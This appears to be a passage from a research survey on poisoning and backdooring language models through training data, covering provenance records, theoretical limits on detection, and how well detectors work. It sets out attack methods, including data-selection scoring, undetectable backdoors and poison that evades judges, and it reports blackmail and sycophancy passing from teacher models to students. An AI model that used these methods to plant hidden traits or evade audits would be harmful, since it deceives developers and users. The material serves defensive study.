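Recording the model's name and version isn't enough. In most of the animal-preference experiments, the teacher and the control teacher were the same model and differed only in the system prompt, so a record that listed "GPT-4.1 nano" for both would not distinguish them. The record therefore has to include the system prompt, though a company may regard its prompts as trade secrets.

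### Rewritten, unlabelled and falsely labelled text

Rewriting a dataset with a model adds another model to the dataset's history. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the original sentences were harmless and the preference came from the model that paraphrased them, so a record that listed only the original writer would omit the source of the preference. Rewriting also doesn't reliably remove a trait already in the data. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, it weakened the attack without stopping it, and in Conmy's blackmail test, the blackmail rate stayed well above its level before fine-tuning.

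A harmful dataset may not come from a model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how each number would affect the model's favourite animal, then excluded numbers from the training calculation if they pushed the model away from the target animal. This was enough to change the animal the model named. The numbers that worked varied between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe.

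Feng and colleagues also study a method that selects from existing text. It starts with pairs of answers in which people or software have marked one as better. Then it keeps the pairs for which a hidden instruction most increases a model's preference for the better answer. The score is

*w* = (*log p*ₛ(better) − *log p*ₛ(worse)) − (*log p*(better) − *log p*(worse))

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer, and *p*ₛ is that probability when the hidden instruction is in place. Every selected answer is genuine and may carry a valid signature from its author. A complete provenance record would need the selection program, its settings and the full original collection, so that an auditor could repeat the selection and ask why it dropped so much.

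Much text has no record of what generated it. People post chatbot answers online under their own names, and a hired tradesperson might paste one into their work. A company could accept only text with a signed generation record, but that would exclude almost everything people write, and a person can sign a false statement that they wrote something.

A supplier could also claim to have used a trusted model when it actually used a cheaper or compromised one. The signature would identify who made the false claim, which may help in a lawsuit but not during training. Hardware evidence like that in Atlas could show which model ran and which file came out. It wouldn't cover text that someone typed in afterwards.

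Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generating model for unwanted traits, as well as tracking where data came from. Testing the model is easier than looking for traces in its number sequences, because a tester can ask the model about owls. A backdoored model could still pass if the tester doesn't know the trigger.

### Whether anyone can verify that data is free of poison

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which NIST cites for its theoretical result on backdoors, argues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without information about the structure of normal data. For example, if every sign with a yellow sticker in a file is labelled "speed limit", an attacker might have added those pictures, or they might come from a town that marks its speed limits with yellow stickers. The file is identical in both cases, so any program that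 examines only the file must give the same verdict for both and be wrong about one of them.

The argument does not rule out detectors that make additional assumptions. For example, someone who knows that no town uses such stickers can reject the file at once. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they build a detection method on that assumption. An attacker who used a weaker backdoor would violate it.

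*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains a model, as a company might for its customers, can plant a backdoor in the model itself. With a secret key, the attacker can then change almost any input slightly so that the model gives the wrong answer. One construction builds a digital-signature check into the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only submit inputs can't find one that reveals the backdoor. For certain simple models with randomly chosen internal features, even someone who can read every weight can't tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

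In this attack, the trainer can plant the backdoor through the choice of random numbers, without poisoning the agreed dataset or departing from the agreed procedure. A proof that the trainer did the arithmetic correctly, like the zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning, therefore needs to be combined with random numbers that the trainer couldn't choose.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned datasets differ from the case in the Goldwasser result, which people sometimes cite as evidence that such datasets are undetectable. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model learns the trigger rule from those examples, the rule must be learnable, so a defender with an equal number of labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found that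 the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

The defender in this proof already has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. In practice, someone has to discover the backdoor before collecting these examples. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a separate task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

| | Khaddaj and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues | Kaneko |
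|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Some training examples | The whole training run | The labels of poisoned examples |
| What the defender examines | The dataset | The finished model | The model, plus labelled examples of the trigger |
| Main assumption | No knowledge of what normal data looks like | Standard cryptography is secure | Poisoned examples resemble the inputs that later set off the backdoor |
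| Conclusion | Backdoors look like natural features | Some backdoors are undetectable | The defender can recover the trigger rule |

These results rule out a general test that certifies any dataset as clean without assumptions about normal data or the attack, though useful detectors may still be possible.

### What detectors can find

Detectors do well on attacks they were built for. Draganov and colleagues first tried their defences on a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. A word-frequency test and a language-model judge both found every poisoned example, and wrongly flagged 0% and 6% of the clean ones, respectively. A judge given information about how the attacks worked also caught all the examples in two datasets designed to change a model's behaviour more subtly.

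The same defences flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers from the researchers' own attack, about the same rate as for clean answers. The researchers even trained a classifier on real samples of the poison, which a defender would not normally have, but filtering with it stopped the attack for only one of the four subjects they tried.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, had more success by examining the dataset as a whole. They averaged the embeddings of all the answers, subtracted the average for a clean model's answers to the same questions, and searched a large list for the 20 topics closest to the difference. Averaging can reveal a bias that is too faint to see in one answer but is repeated across thousands. For a dataset with a hidden bias in favor of the United Kingdom, one version of the method found "telly", "bloke" and "chap".

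The method worked much better when they knew which model had written the data:

| Reference answers | Hidden subject found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| From a clean copy of the same model | 97% | 7% |
| From other models | 57% | 11% |

An accurate record of which model generated the data would therefore help detectors as well as deny-lists, because defenders would know which model to use for comparison. A false record could lead them to use the wrong one.

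These datasets were entirely poisoned and each had one hidden subject, so the method might miss poison that makes up only part of a dataset. Jürß and Liò didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could run the same calculation and discard the answers that contributed most to the signal, though this might also weaken the attack.

The method also looks for meaning in the text, and number sequences may not contain any. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that people can't see the patterns in such data and that investigators must use the model itself to find them. In digit networks, Madl compared each student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher had moved, and could predict almost perfectly, before training, which students would acquire the trait. The test needs the teacher's weights, and it wasn't reliable for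 language models.

Other checks become possible once the student has been trained. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights. Draganov and colleagues asked models simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had a language model judge the answers. The judge flagged every evaluation as suspicious when the attack's preference was always active, but it also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when a trigger controlled the preference.

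Madl found a similar gap with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even though Madl had excluded words that signal agreement or correction from training. Four kinds of audit missed the sycophancy in two model families. For behaviour of this kind, Madl recommends controlling the teacher and the training process, because no check on the finished model worked.
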